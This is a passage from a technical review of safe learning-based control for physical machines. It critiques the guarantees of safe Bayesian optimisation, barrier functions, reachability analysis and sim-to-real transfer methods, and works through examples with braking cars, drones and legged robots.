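One remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt from Fiedler and colleagues, calculates β at every step from a modern version of the theorem instead of using a constant value. Given the true norm, it had no unsafe runs in 10,000 on a function where SafeOpt with β = 2 had 2,862. This corrects how the software sets β, but engineers still have to supply the norm bound B and the right kernel.

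Their other remedy, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), does not use B for safety. It certifies a new setting if

measured value − noise bound − L × distance ≥ limit

where the distance is from the measured setting to the new one. With a measured value of 1.0, a noise bound of 0.1, a limit of 0 and L = 3, every setting within 0.3 is safe. Jiang and colleagues used nearly the same calculation for slip, but with a Gaussian process's bound in place of a single measurement. In LoSBO the Gaussian process only suggests where to look next, so a bad model can waste trials but can't make them unsafe. If L and the noise bound are right, the guarantee holds with certainty. LoSBO had no unsafe runs in the same experiments, and only 0.018% of its runs could not start exploring.

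However, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function, which is unknown for a real machine, and added 10%. In the 2025 paper, they suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulator, and leave practitioners to judge case by case whether the assumptions hold. LoSBO also does not guarantee that the search will make progress.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. One of their examples shows how steep a function can be at the edge of stability. In it, each time step multiplies a machine's distance from rest by a setting a. After 100,000 steps, a = 0.9999 has reduced the distance to almost nothing, while a = 1.0001 has multiplied it by 22,000. A Lipschitz constant that covered both settings would be so large that LoSBO could hardly explore.

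Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm from data. Their program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and picks a value near the top of the range of their norms. The estimate was too low for 2 of 200 artificial functions, well below the failure rate the guarantee allows. They also tuned the controller of a real pendulum on a rotating arm, and all 30 trials were safe. But the proof assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, and they acknowledge that nobody has access to that distribution.

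Wenzel and colleagues infer the norm from how the fitted model's norm grows as the measured points become denser. Their method requires noise-free measurements at points that are all safe to try, and it doesn't cover the common bell-shaped kernel. It could help approximate a controller that a computer can already evaluate, but a robot exploring unknown dynamics has no such measurements.

*Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes a simpler fix, which is to multiply the fitted model's norm by a safety factor greater than 1. The data do not show how large that factor must be. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) still lists tighter certified bounds on the norm as an open problem.

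### Allowing some failures

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) assumes nothing about the shape of the safety function. In return, it allows up to a chosen fraction α of the trials to be unsafe.

After each trial, the computer raises β if the setting was unsafe and lowers it slightly if it was safe. If unsafe trials accumulate too quickly, β becomes infinite and only the starting settings remain available until the count is back on target. This limits the failure rate even if the model is badly wrong, because the correction depends on observed outcomes, not the model's predictions. In simulations with the wrong kernel, SafeOpt missed its target of no unsafe trials, while the conformal method met its targets of 10%, 20% and 30% unsafe trials.

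The method still needs a safe starting set and feedback on safety after every trial. That feedback must either be noiseless or have independent errors, with a known bound on how often large errors occur. In one of the tests, on film recommendation, a trial counted as unsafe if the user gave the film fewer than four stars out of five. For a robot, α = 0.1 over 100 trials would allow ten crashes. The method therefore suits tuning in which a violation wastes time or causes wear, but it cannot certify a region that the machine must never leave.

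### Noise with rare, large errors

Real-β-SafeOpt and the theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues both assume sub-Gaussian noise, meaning that large errors are at most about as common as under a bell curve of known width. LoSBO assumes a hard limit on every error. A laser scanner whose beam sometimes passes through a glass door can violate either assumption.

*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence bounds for several broader kinds of noise, including noise for which engineers know only the variance. It also covers correlated errors, such as those of a position estimate that drifts in one direction for several seconds.

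Weaker assumptions about noise can make the bounds much wider. With 2,500 grid points and δ = 1%, the formulas from Teutsch and colleagues multiply the noise by about 5 if it is sub-Gaussian, but by about 700 if only its variance is known. Their bounds still require B to be known.

### The constants in the code

Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 in their pendulum experiment because the theoretical bounds were too conservative for efficient learning. They acknowledge that the safety condition then holds with high probability for each state separately rather than jointly for all states.

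If the Gaussian model is right, bounds of two standard deviations contain the true value at any one state about 95% of the time. A safe region requires the bounds to hold at every state at once. If the errors at 100 states were independent, the chance that all 100 bounds held would be less than 1%. Errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, so the real chance is higher, but Berkenkamp and colleagues do not calculate it. The theorem therefore gives no value of δ for the pendulum experiment, in which the pendulum never fell.

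Using local Lipschitz constants for the Lyapunov function instead of a global one allows smaller margins where the function is less steep. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that this does not affect the guarantees, which is correct if each local constant covers every state the machine might reach in the next step. The fixed multiplier is therefore the more serious departure from the theorem.

### Where learning starts

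The starting region is the easiest premise to test on hardware, because it is small and engineers can push the machine gently around its resting state. In LoSBO, wrongly trusting a starting setting can cause a bad trial, but it doesn't affect later certificates, because each follows from a measured value. A mistake matters more in the pendulum method, where the grid test cannot confirm the states closest to rest. The policy steers the machine towards those states from everywhere else in the region, so if the machine is not stable there, the proof fails for the whole region.

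### A state with something missing

The theorem also requires that the next state depend only on the current state and action. This can fail even with good sensors if engineers have left a variable out of the state, such as the coil temperature in the soft limb of Sue and colleagues. The same recorded state and action can then lead to different outcomes, and the model may wrongly treat the difference as random noise.

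*Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* calculates the effect of one such omission, the direction of a drone's thrust. The usual stopping barrier requires only the car's stopping distance, v²/(2a), whichever way the thrust points. If the thrust is more than 90° away from the escape direction, it cannot slow the drone until the body has turned far enough. In the meantime, the drone travels at least

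v(φ − π/2)/ω

where φ is the angle between the thrust and the escape direction in radians, and ω is the fastest rate of turn.

The simulated drone could brake at 22 m/s² and turn at 3.05 radians per second. At 5 m/s, the stopping barrier requires 0.57 m of clearance. If the thrust points straight at the obstacle, the drone travels 2.6 m while turning before it can begin to brake, so it needs at least 3.1 m. In that case, the barrier certifies distances between 0.57 m and 3.1 m as safe even though the drone cannot avoid a collision from them.

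A fixed safety margin is a poor remedy because the extra distance needed depends on both speed and thrust direction. With 4 m of clearance, the stopping barrier allows speeds up to 13.3 m/s regardless of thrust direction. In simulation, an escape manoeuvre succeeded from speeds up to 13.1 m/s when the thrust already pointed away from the obstacle, but only up to 8.3 m/s when it was 90° from that direction and 0.8 m/s when it pointed at the obstacle.

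The stopping barrier's failure rates of 15% and 25% in simulation come from 20 head-on encounters with a moving obstacle and 20 flights to a goal behind an obstacle. The drone completed all 20 flights around a turning obstacle. The rates are not collision rates, because flights that ran out of time also counted as failures. They also don't show how often a drone would fail in ordinary use, because each scenario had only 20 flights and was chosen to expose the problem. The formula is stronger evidence, because it applies to any drone with a limited rate of turn.

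The improved barrier, which includes the last thrust direction, is very cautious. With 4 m of clearance and the thrust 90° off, it allows only 1.3 m/s. It certifies only that an escape exists at the current moment, not that the controller will keep the drone in the region afterward.

The proof for the version that completed every flight leaves out one small effect, the extra speed the drone gains while its motors reduce their thrust. When the simulation allowed for this effect in full, the drone completed only 55% of the head-on encounters and 35% of the flights around the turning obstacle.

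## What happens to the certificate when the machine or its surroundings change?

The certificate for the braking car relies on a deceleration of 8 m/s², so at 20 m/s the safe region begins 25 m from the obstacle. On a wet road, the same brakes may achieve only 4 m/s². The stopping distance v²/(2a) is then 50 m, so at that speed the positions between 25 m and 50 m from the obstacle are certified as safe but are unsafe. A car that brakes fully only when it reaches the certified edge will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

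### Which changes break which regions

Whether a region remains valid after a change depends partly on how engineers computed it. A region of attraction, like the one Berkenkamp and colleagues learn, is valid only for one policy. A reachability calculation produces its own safety policy and a region that holds for every disturbance up to a stated bound. In the earlier car example, allowing for a loss of 2 m/s² of braking put the region's edge at 33 m.

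Replacing the task policy invalidates a region of attraction, so engineers have to recompute it, in addition to any statistical tests they run beforehand. The reachability region still holds, because the safety policy takes over at its edge no matter what software was driving. That region becomes invalid if the update also makes the safety policy brake more gently.

Brake wear that lowers the deceleration to 6.5 m/s² is still within the bound, so the 33 m edge remains valid. A region of attraction may also remain valid after such a change, but its certificate usually doesn't specify how large a change is allowed.

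A payload is harder to cover with a fixed bound because its effect depends on the machine's action. If a load doubles the inertia of a robot arm's joint, a torque that should produce 2 rad/s² produces 1, and a torque that should produce 6 produces 3, so the error triples when the torque does. Shih, Meier and Rai point out in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that robot arms easily violate bounds that ignore the action. Similarly, a car at constant speed moves much as it would on a dry road when the road is wet, but it responds differently when it brakes.

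Wind and road surface can change within seconds and from one place to the next. A reachability region stays valid as long as the change is within the disturbance bound it assumes. The wet road reduces braking by 4 m/s², twice the allowance, so the 33 m edge is also wrong. A region of attraction learned in still air stays valid in wind only if its confidence bounds happen to be wide enough.

Neither kind of region covers a camera knocked out of position or a new delay, because both proofs assume that the measured state is the true state. The margin that engineers add for ordinary estimation errors helps only if the new error stays within it.

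Other road users change the constraint set rather than the car's dynamics. When a van pulls out 20 m ahead, the free distance can suddenly drop from 60 m to 20 m. The car is then outside its region without having driven across the edge. Neither kind of region remains valid in this case unless the calculation included the van, with limits on its position and speed.

### Comparing predicted and observed motion

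If a car brakes at 4 m/s² when its model predicts 8 m/s², the difference measures the error in its certificate. The error also appears in the stopping margin m, which should stay constant under full braking. If the software still uses a = 8 m/s² on the wet road, m falls at half the car's speed, initially 10 m/s.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, use errors in the machine's model both to learn a safe region and to detect when that region is wrong. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, they learn the model's error with a Gaussian process, which gives a 95% interval for the error at each state. A reachability calculation then assumes the worst error in that interval and computes a safety value for each state, which is the smallest clearance the machine would reach if it responded to that error as well as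 possible. A switching filter lets the learning policy act wherever this value is above zero.

The intervals can be wrong at some states without endangering the machine. Fisac and colleagues proved that the safety policy can keep the machine inside any contour of V, as long as the interval contains the true d at every state on that contour. If the intervals are wrong near the edge of the safe region, the machine can retreat to an inner contour where they are correct.

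Suppose only the last 20 m before the obstacle are wet. A car on the contour m = 20 m would stop just before the wet stretch, so the dry-road model is right all along that contour. If the whole road is wet, every contour is wrong, because m falls during full braking wherever the car is. Retreating then does not help, and the car needs a new calculation.

Ideally, the computer would decide when to retreat by calculating the probability that at least one suitable contour exists. This requires the joint probability of d at many states, and the numerical methods of the time could handle only about 25 states efficiently. In their flights, Fisac and colleagues used a check that needed less computation. After new measurements, the computer updates its estimate of d at the current state and calculates the probability that d lies in the interval used for the region. If this probability falls below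 a chosen threshold, the safety policy takes over and steers towards higher V.

For example, suppose the interval runs from −0.98 to 0.98 m/s², based on an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If new measurements move the estimate to 0.5, the probability that the true value lies inside the interval drops from 95% to 83%. At 0.98, it is 50%. With a threshold of 80%, the learning policy would keep control at 0.5 and lose it at 0.98.

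The less demanding check gives a much weaker guarantee. It limits the chance that V falls at the current moment, but does not show that the machine can reach a contour where the model is right. It also assumes that d changes gradually from state to state, so it gives little warning of a sudden change such as a sheet of ice.

Old data can also delay detection of a change. If a Gaussian process weights all data equally and has an hour of dry braking data, one wet braking will barely change its estimate. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another input so that recent measurements count for more.

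### A drone that learned not to trust its model

In tests of the method, real quadrotors learned to follow a target height between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The model had two variables, height and vertical speed, and a motion-capture system measured each quadrotor's state.

In one flight, the learning policy started with all its weights at zero, so the drone fell. When it reached the edge of a region computed for disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s², the safety policy applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. The safety policy intervened repeatedly until, after about 40 seconds, the learning policy was able to climb. After a minute, the drone was roughly following its target and had never crashed. This flight used a fixed region and no online check.

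Another flight used both region updates and the check. After 10 seconds of data, the computer took about 2 seconds to calculate a new region, which was too large because it was based on too little data. The check caught this error soon afterward, when the drone measured disturbances near the limits of the learned intervals, and the safety policy repeatedly kept the drone away from the floor. The region based on 20 seconds of data was smaller, though still larger than the original, and the check was not triggered again.

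Fisac and colleagues also disturbed the drone in flight by switching on a fan after about 45 seconds. The fan stood on the floor and pointed slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the ground. The safe region was fixed and allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s². The drone hit the floor several times without the check. With it, the drone turned back when its motion stopped matching the model, and avoided the airflow for the rest of the flight.

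One flight with the check and one without are enough to demonstrate the mechanism but not to estimate a failure rate. The set-up also suited the method, because the fan had less effect higher up and the drone could retreat there. With strong wind throughout the room, the drone would have had no calmer area to retreat to, like a car on a road that is wet everywhere.

### Recalculating the region in service

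The drone's computer needed 2 seconds to compute a new region, and a car at 20 m/s travels 40 m in that time. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) shortened the calculation by starting from the old region instead of from scratch, solving the problem on a coarse grid before refining it, and splitting the model into parts that the computer could solve separately.

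In a simulated test, a drone whose region allowed for disturbances of up to 0.3 m/s² met wind that averaged 3 m/s² near the ground. It retreated to an inner contour and waited for the update. In the new model, the wind pushed it away from the floor, so it could descend again. The calculation took 0.71 seconds instead of 2.43, although the drone spent most of the wait collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process. For a simulated drone with ten variables, the update took 206.6 seconds on average. A drone can stay in a small region for that long, but a car at 20 m/s would travel about 4 km.

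To avoid recalculating the whole region, Shih and colleagues train a safety policy before deployment for a range of masses, with the mass as an extra input. In operation, the computer estimates the mass from the machine's motion and simulates the safety policy for each mass that is still plausible. The task continues only if the machine keeps enough distance from the obstacle in the worst of these simulations. The computation takes 0.10 to 0.25 seconds per step, depending on the machine.

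The table shows how often simulated machines avoided an obstacle in 200 runs from difficult starting states, when the true mass could differ most from the assumed one.

| Simulated machine | Fixed region | Updated region |
|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 85% | 99.5% |
| Three-link arm | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Three-link arm with wrongly modelled damping | 64.5% | 87% |
| Eight-variable drone | 85% | 95% |

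Updating helped in every case, but the undamped three-link arm still hit the obstacle in about 60% of runs. A better mass estimate helps little if the learned safety policy cannot steer the arm clear. The safety argument also holds only if the true mass is among those the computer simulates.

### A 38-gram drone in the wind

*Neural Barriers* tests adaptation on hardware. A 38 g Crazyflie drone flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind from three fans, and had to stay at least 1 m from the centre of each. A small network learned the effect of the wind during the flight, and the computer added a safety margin based on the network's errors over roughly the last second. If the wind changes, these errors grow, so the margin can widen before the network has learned the new conditions.

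The table shows averages over five flights with each barrier.

| Barrier | Time too close to an obstacle | Average distance from the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, without learning the wind's effect | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Learned in flight, starting after 2,400 measurements | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Learned in flight, starting after 500 measurements | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Two earlier adaptive barriers | 53% | 0.06 m |

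0.38% of a 150-second flight is about 0.6 seconds. The new method was far safer than the earlier adaptive barriers, but less safe than the cautious barrier that did not learn. Waiting for 2,400 measurements (about 20 seconds) instead of 500 before training the network cut violations by almost three quarters, although five flights are too few to measure this difference well.

The drone's margin had a target confidence of 90%, but it relied on an approximate measurement of the disturbance. *Neural Barriers* also derives a stricter margin that avoids the approximation. In one simulated test, the stricter margin kept the robot 1.1 m from the obstacle on average, compared with 0.16 m for the approximate one. In simulation, the approximate intervals also contained the true disturbance less often than intended until about 10 seconds of data had accumulated, and a drone that has just met a new wind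 similarly lacks data on it.

### Borrowing a certificate

Engineers would also like to design a barrier for a simple model, or for one machine, and reuse it on another. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, do this by subtracting a margin for the mismatch:

barrier on new machine = barrier on simple model − margin(mismatch)

If the simple model gives a barrier value of 1.0 and the mismatch requires a margin of 0.4, the new barrier value is 0.6. In simulation, Bousias and colleagues took a barrier for a point that can accelerate in any direction and used it on a full drone model. The drone flew between spherical obstacles without a collision, although its planned path ran through some of them.

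This flight is weak evidence for the margin. Bousias and colleagues compare the drone with a point at the same position and velocity, so the mismatch in their formula, and therefore the margin, is zero at every state. Their formula does not measure the important difference, which is that a drone has to turn before it can accelerate in a new direction.

A related gap in the proof is that it applies the safety condition to every action, while a barrier function guarantees only that at least one available action satisfies it. To transfer the certificate, engineers would also have to show that the drone can produce the accelerations that the simple barrier relies on.

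Bhave and Khound transfer a barrier to new surroundings rather than to a new machine. They describe the machine's state relative to each obstacle, so they can use the same network on any map of stationary spheres. The description must include everything that affects the machine's motion relative to the obstacle, or the transfer must account for anything left out.

In simulation, an aircraft approaching an obstacle from below could brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it down. From above, it could brake harder by using its thrust. A barrier that ignored the direction to the obstacle could not distinguish these cases. In 65 runs from below where braking alone could have prevented a collision, this barrier led to 16 collisions, compared with 5 for a barrier that included the direction. From above, the two barriers performed about equally well.

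### Why shrinking is easier to justify than growing

Enlarging a safe region is harder to justify than shrinking it. If a vehicle brakes fully and decelerates at only 4 m/s², a certificate based on 8 m/s² is wrong, and engineers can shrink the region as soon as they have a smaller one that still holds. Repeated braking at 8 m/s² doesn't prove that the next stretch of road is dry, so to enlarge the region they have to justify a claim about states that the machine may not have visited under the present conditions. Mistakes in enlarging are also more serious, because a region that is too large can cause a crash, while shrinking one unnecessarily usually causes delay.

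The smaller region must still be forward invariant, so engineers cannot simply cut off the states nearest the obstacle. For example, "at least 60 m away at any speed" is not a safe region for the car, because a moving car at 60 m crosses that line before it can stop. The contours of V avoid this problem, as long as the model is right along them.

Evidence that the safe region can grow is also harder to collect. A car that keeps 50 m from obstacles seldom needs to brake hard, so it gathers little evidence about whether the road has dried. It can test its brakes where there is plenty of room, but the result may not apply to the next bend. The oversized region that Fisac and colleagues obtained from 10 seconds of data shows that a region can grow too large even when nobody has changed the surroundings.

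Never enlarging the region can also keep a machine from completing its task. Shih and colleagues simulated a car with only a rough estimate of its own speed. With its initial, cautious region, the car avoided an obstacle but missed its goal. When it updated its speed estimate and enlarged the region, it reached the goal safely. Developers could let a machine shrink its region automatically but enlarge it only after separate tests. This approach may also be easier to reconcile with the rules on updating approved products.

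### When the car is already outside

When the safe region shrinks, the machine may already be outside it. A car 40 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s is inside the dry-road region, but it needs 50 m to stop on the wet road. Even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. No action satisfies the barrier filter in this state, so the software has to fall back on braking as hard as possible. Braking removes 80% of the car's kinetic energy before impact, but the car can avoid the obstacle only if it also has room to steer away.

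A machine outside its certified region can sometimes still recover, because the region may be smaller than it needs to be. Bhave and Khound started a simulated drone 288 times close to an obstacle and moving towards it. The drone never collided in the 48 starts inside its learned region, or in the 55 starts that were outside the region but where braking could still save it. In the remaining 185 starts, braking alone could not save the drone, and it crashed in 183, even with a filter that checked a braking manoeuvre in advance.

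A car should therefore switch to the smaller region before it reaches the wet road, using a weather forecast or a rain sensor instead of waiting for its braking to worsen. If its sensors reach only 25 m ahead and its expected deceleration on the wet road is 4 m/s², it has to slow to about 14 m/s before it leaves the dry road.

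## Can the gap between simulation and the real machine be bounded?

A car's safe region can be wrong even when the car is new and the road is dry. If engineers compute the region in a simulator whose brakes work better than the real ones, its edge will be too close to the obstacle. They can bound this simulation gap and add a margin, or train a policy that tolerates it. Both approaches require knowing how far the simulator is from the real machine, which engineers can't learn from simulated data alone.

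### What simulators get wrong

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, catalogue the sources of the gap. One source is contact, such as that made by a gripper, a foot or a tyre. Real materials deform under pressure and switch between sticking and slipping, but most simulators treat bodies as rigid and simplify friction.

Delay is another source of the gap. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured a delay of 3 ms in a four-legged robot's motor control loop and typically 15–19 ms in its walking controller. They also found that motors with strong corrections could be stable in simulation but oscillate in reality.

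Simulators often leave out the limits of real motors. A motor's torque levels off as the current rises, and it also falls as the battery's voltage drops, an effect few simulators model. Suppose a drone's full thrust gives it an upward acceleration of 15 m/s² before subtracting gravity. It can then slow a fall at 5.2 m/s² and needs 0.87 m to stop from 3 m/s. If a low battery cuts the thrust by 10%, the drone needs 1.22 m.

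Simulators also tend to supply the exact state, but a real robot has to estimate it. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which describes work with a robot hand, lists camera calibration, changing light and hidden objects among the causes of error.

All of these errors carry over to a region computed in a simulator, because it consists of the states from which the simulated machine stays safe. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² without delay, so at 20 m/s its safe region begins 25 m from the obstacle. If the real tyres allow only 7 m/s² and the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, the real car needs 32.6 m to stop. It would hit the obstacle from 26 m away, where the simulated car stops safely, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

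Learning can make this worse because, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn, a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. Similarly, a method that enlarges a safe region adds states wherever the simulator is too favourable.

### Three experiments with one name

Researchers use "sim-to-real" for three kinds of experiment, in which they take a controller

- from a mathematical model of a few equations to a detailed physics simulator,
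- from one simulator to another with different parameters or physics, often called "sim-to-sim", or
- from a simulator to hardware.

Only a hardware test can expose an error that nobody thought to model. The other two can still help engineers study errors they already know about.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, studied one such error. They trained a policy on a simulated drone that took up any commanded tilt at once, and then tested it on a second simulated drone that had to turn first. They proved that the probability of staying safe falls by at most

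L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

where e₀ is the initial error in tilt and D is the total change in the commanded tilt over the flight. A fraction α of the tilt error remains after each step, β is the error that each unit of change in the command adds, and L measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's path. If α is 0.9, dividing by 1 − α multiplies the errors by ten. Rabiei and colleagues tried 100 starting states for each setting of the controller that turns the drone. The drone left its permitted area only when that controller was both slow and poorly damped.

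This is useful advice for designing the controller, but the theorem assumes that the two drones would move identically if they had the same tilt. A real drone also differs from the simple model in ways unrelated to tilt.

Tests on hardware can also mislead if they measure only whether the robot completes its task. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a robot may place objects accurately while exceeding its force limits, or avoid collisions while losing the margin it needs to recover.

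### The simulation-gap function

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, bound the error of a mathematical model relative to a simulator. Their bound varies with the state and the action, so a controller needs a large margin only where the model is poor. They construct it in four steps:

1. Choose sample states so that every state lies within a fixed distance, the spacing, of one of them.
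2. From each sample state, apply each action for one time step in both the model and the simulator. The simulator includes random noise, so repeat its step 1,000 times and average the results.
3. Fit a function of state and action that is at least as large as the measured difference at every sample, and otherwise as small as possible.
4. Use Lipschitz constants to cover the states between the samples, and add an allowance for error in the averages.

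The result is

gap(state, action) = fitted error + L × spacing + sampling allowance

Suppose the model predicts that 0.1 s of full braking slows a car from 20 to 19.2 m/s, but the simulator gives 19.25 m/s on average. The fitted error is 0.05 m/s. If L × spacing and the sampling allowance each add 0.01 m/s, the gap is 0.07 m/s. The controller has to be safe even if the car loses 0.07 m/s less speed than predicted every 0.1 s, which means braking at 7.3 m/s² instead of 8. At 20 m/s, the edge of the safe region moves from 25 m to 27.4 m.

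*Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) introduced an earlier version for simulators without noise. In a test, a controller designed from the model alone let a simulated pendulum leave its supposedly invariant region. When the design accounted for the gap, the region was smaller and the pendulum stayed within the permitted states.

The 2024 paper claimed "100% correctness guarantees", but the proof assumed that the simulator gives the same result every time. For the 2026 paper, the researchers ran the earlier controller for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, 1,000 times from the same starting state in a simulator with noise. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. With a controller designed using the new gap function, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

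The new guarantee is weaker than that result suggests, because it covers only the average next state. A robot in a corridor could drift into the left wall in half its runs and into the right wall in the other half, and its average path would still run safely down the middle. The 1,000 runs are therefore better evidence about individual collisions than the theorem is.

Sangeerth and colleagues give the guarantee a probability of 95.95%, but their proof bounds the chance of a misleading average for only one state and action at a time, then treats the result as if it held for all of them together. The joint probability could be much lower, as it could for the pendulum of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

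The bound is also very loose. It allows an error of about 0.11 m in each direction per 0.01 s step, while the model itself moves at most 0.01 m per step. If the worst error occurred at every step, the robot could cross its 4 m room in less than 0.4 s, and no controller could prevent that. Sangeerth and colleagues don't explain in detail how they designed the controller, so a reader can't see how it could guarantee anything against such errors.

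The method needs a lot of data even for this robot, which has only three state variables. At the reported spacing, covering the whole state space takes at least 4.9 million sample states. With 441 actions and 1,000 repeats for each, that makes about two trillion simulated steps, or nearly 70 million per second over the 8.7 hours of data collection. The researchers may have greatly reduced this work by using the fact that the robot moves the same way everywhere on a flat floor. For a machine without that kind of symmetry, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for any grid.

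A tighter bound would still not reach the real robot. The total error of the model satisfies

|real − model| ≤ |real − simulator| + |simulator − model|

Despite its name, the simulation-gap function bounds only the last term. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely resembles reality, and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaced the fitted function with a neural network, but its data also came from simulators.

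### Training in many simulators at once

In domain randomisation, engineers train one policy in many versions of a simulator, each with different values for quantities such as mass, friction and delay. The policy cannot rely on any one value, so it is more likely to work on a machine whose exact values are unknown.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) gives a short history of randomising simulations. In 2017, researchers trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2018, others randomised the simulated dynamics, and a robot pushed real objects without further training. But for a walking robot, randomising the dynamics was not enough, and researchers first had to improve the model of its motors, then randomise only what remained uncertain.

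*Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as a range of simulators broad enough to include the real world. However, the range covers only the quantities that engineers chose to vary. *Physical AI* notes that this limit applies even to methods that widen the range automatically as the policy improves. For example, varying the friction of a rigid robot arm does not prepare a policy for an arm that bends.

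*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show that even very accurate simulators can produce an unsafe policy. Suppose a fast route leads into a hazard 51% of the time in every simulator and 52% in reality, while a slow route does so 50% of the time in simulation and 51% in reality. If the limit is 51%, training selects the fast route because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation. In reality, the fast route exceeds the limit and only the slow route meets it. Each simulator is wrong by only one percentage point, but training pushes the policy up to the limit and leaves no room for that error.

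### Charging the policy for disagreement

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) adds that room during training. Each unsafe event has a cost, and the policy must keep its expected total cost below a budget. The total is discounted, so a cost one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is slightly less than 1.

As and colleagues proved that

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × expected discrepancy

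where the simulated cost is an average over the randomised simulators. The discrepancy is the distance between the simulated and real next states, or between their distributions if the outcome is random. L is the Lipschitz constant of the expected future cost.

If a discrepancy of size D puts the machine in a slightly different state, its future cost changes by at most L × D. This can happen at every step, and with discounting, all future steps together count as 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound has an additional factor of γ because each discrepancy affects costs only from the next step on.

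With γ = 0.99, the multiplier on L is 99. If L is 1 and the discrepancy averages 0.01, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by up to 0.99. A policy with a budget of 5 would have to keep its simulated cost at or below 4.01.

The gap between simulation and the real machine is unknown until the machine runs, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. At each training step, several simulators with different parameters predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR sums the variances of their predictions across the state variables, multiplies the sum by a weight λ and adds the result to the cost.

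For example, if three simulators predict that a car's next speed will be 19.2, 19.3 and 19.4 m/s, the variance is 0.0067. With λ = 45, the penalty is 0.3. If all three predict 19.3, the penalty is zero. The policy therefore learns to avoid states and actions where the simulators disagree.

Unlike a safe region, a budget above zero permits some unsafe events, and the theorem limits only their expected total cost.

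### A model race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena, with a higher cost for faster collisions. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and it incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs could strike each other.

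In the SPiDR experiments, every policy was trained in simulation, followed by five trials on the real car and ten on the real Go1. Plain domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation on both tasks but greatly exceeded it on the hardware. SPiDR met the limit both in simulation and on the hardware. Repeating the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm gave the same result.

The extra caution did little harm to performance. The Go1 followed its commands about as well with SPiDR as with plain randomisation. The car did better with SPiDR, because with plain randomisation it often drove too fast and overshot the goal. SPiDR completed all of its Go1 trials, while another method designed to tolerate model errors completed only about 12%. That comparison is uneven, because the other method trained in a single simulator without randomisation.

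A simpler remedy would be to train with a stricter limit. As and colleagues tried this, but the car exceeded the real limit even when the training limit was zero, partly because the learning algorithm did not reach zero cost in simulation. A single stricter limit also adds the same caution everywhere, whereas the disagreement penalty adds it mainly where the car's behaviour is hard to predict.

These experiments are strong evidence that meeting a limit across many simulators does not ensure that a real robot will meet it. They are weaker evidence for SPiDR's guarantee, because five or ten trials are too few to reveal rare failures and the researchers used the hardware to choose λ. The researchers recommend starting with a large λ and lowering it on the real machine until the measured cost is close to the budget. On the car, they tested values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 was enough to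 meet the limit. This procedure is sensible if the first value is cautious enough, but the evidence that 45 was enough came from measurements on the car, not from the theorem.

### When all the simulators are wrong

SPiDR's safety theorem requires the penalty to be at least γL/(1 − γ) times the worst discrepancy between any of the simulators and the real machine. The paper acknowledges that L and the discrepancy can only be estimated with data from the real system.

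Disagreement among simulators can be a poor substitute for their discrepancy from the real machine. If every simulated car brakes at between 7.5 and 8.5 m/s², the simulators nearly agree about full braking. If the real car brakes at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the discrepancy is large, but the penalty stays small because the simulators still nearly agree. Luo and Ma's separately trained networks have the same weakness.

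As and colleagues do prove a link between the two quantities:

discrepancy ≤ C₁ × disagreement + C₂ε + terms that shrink with more simulators

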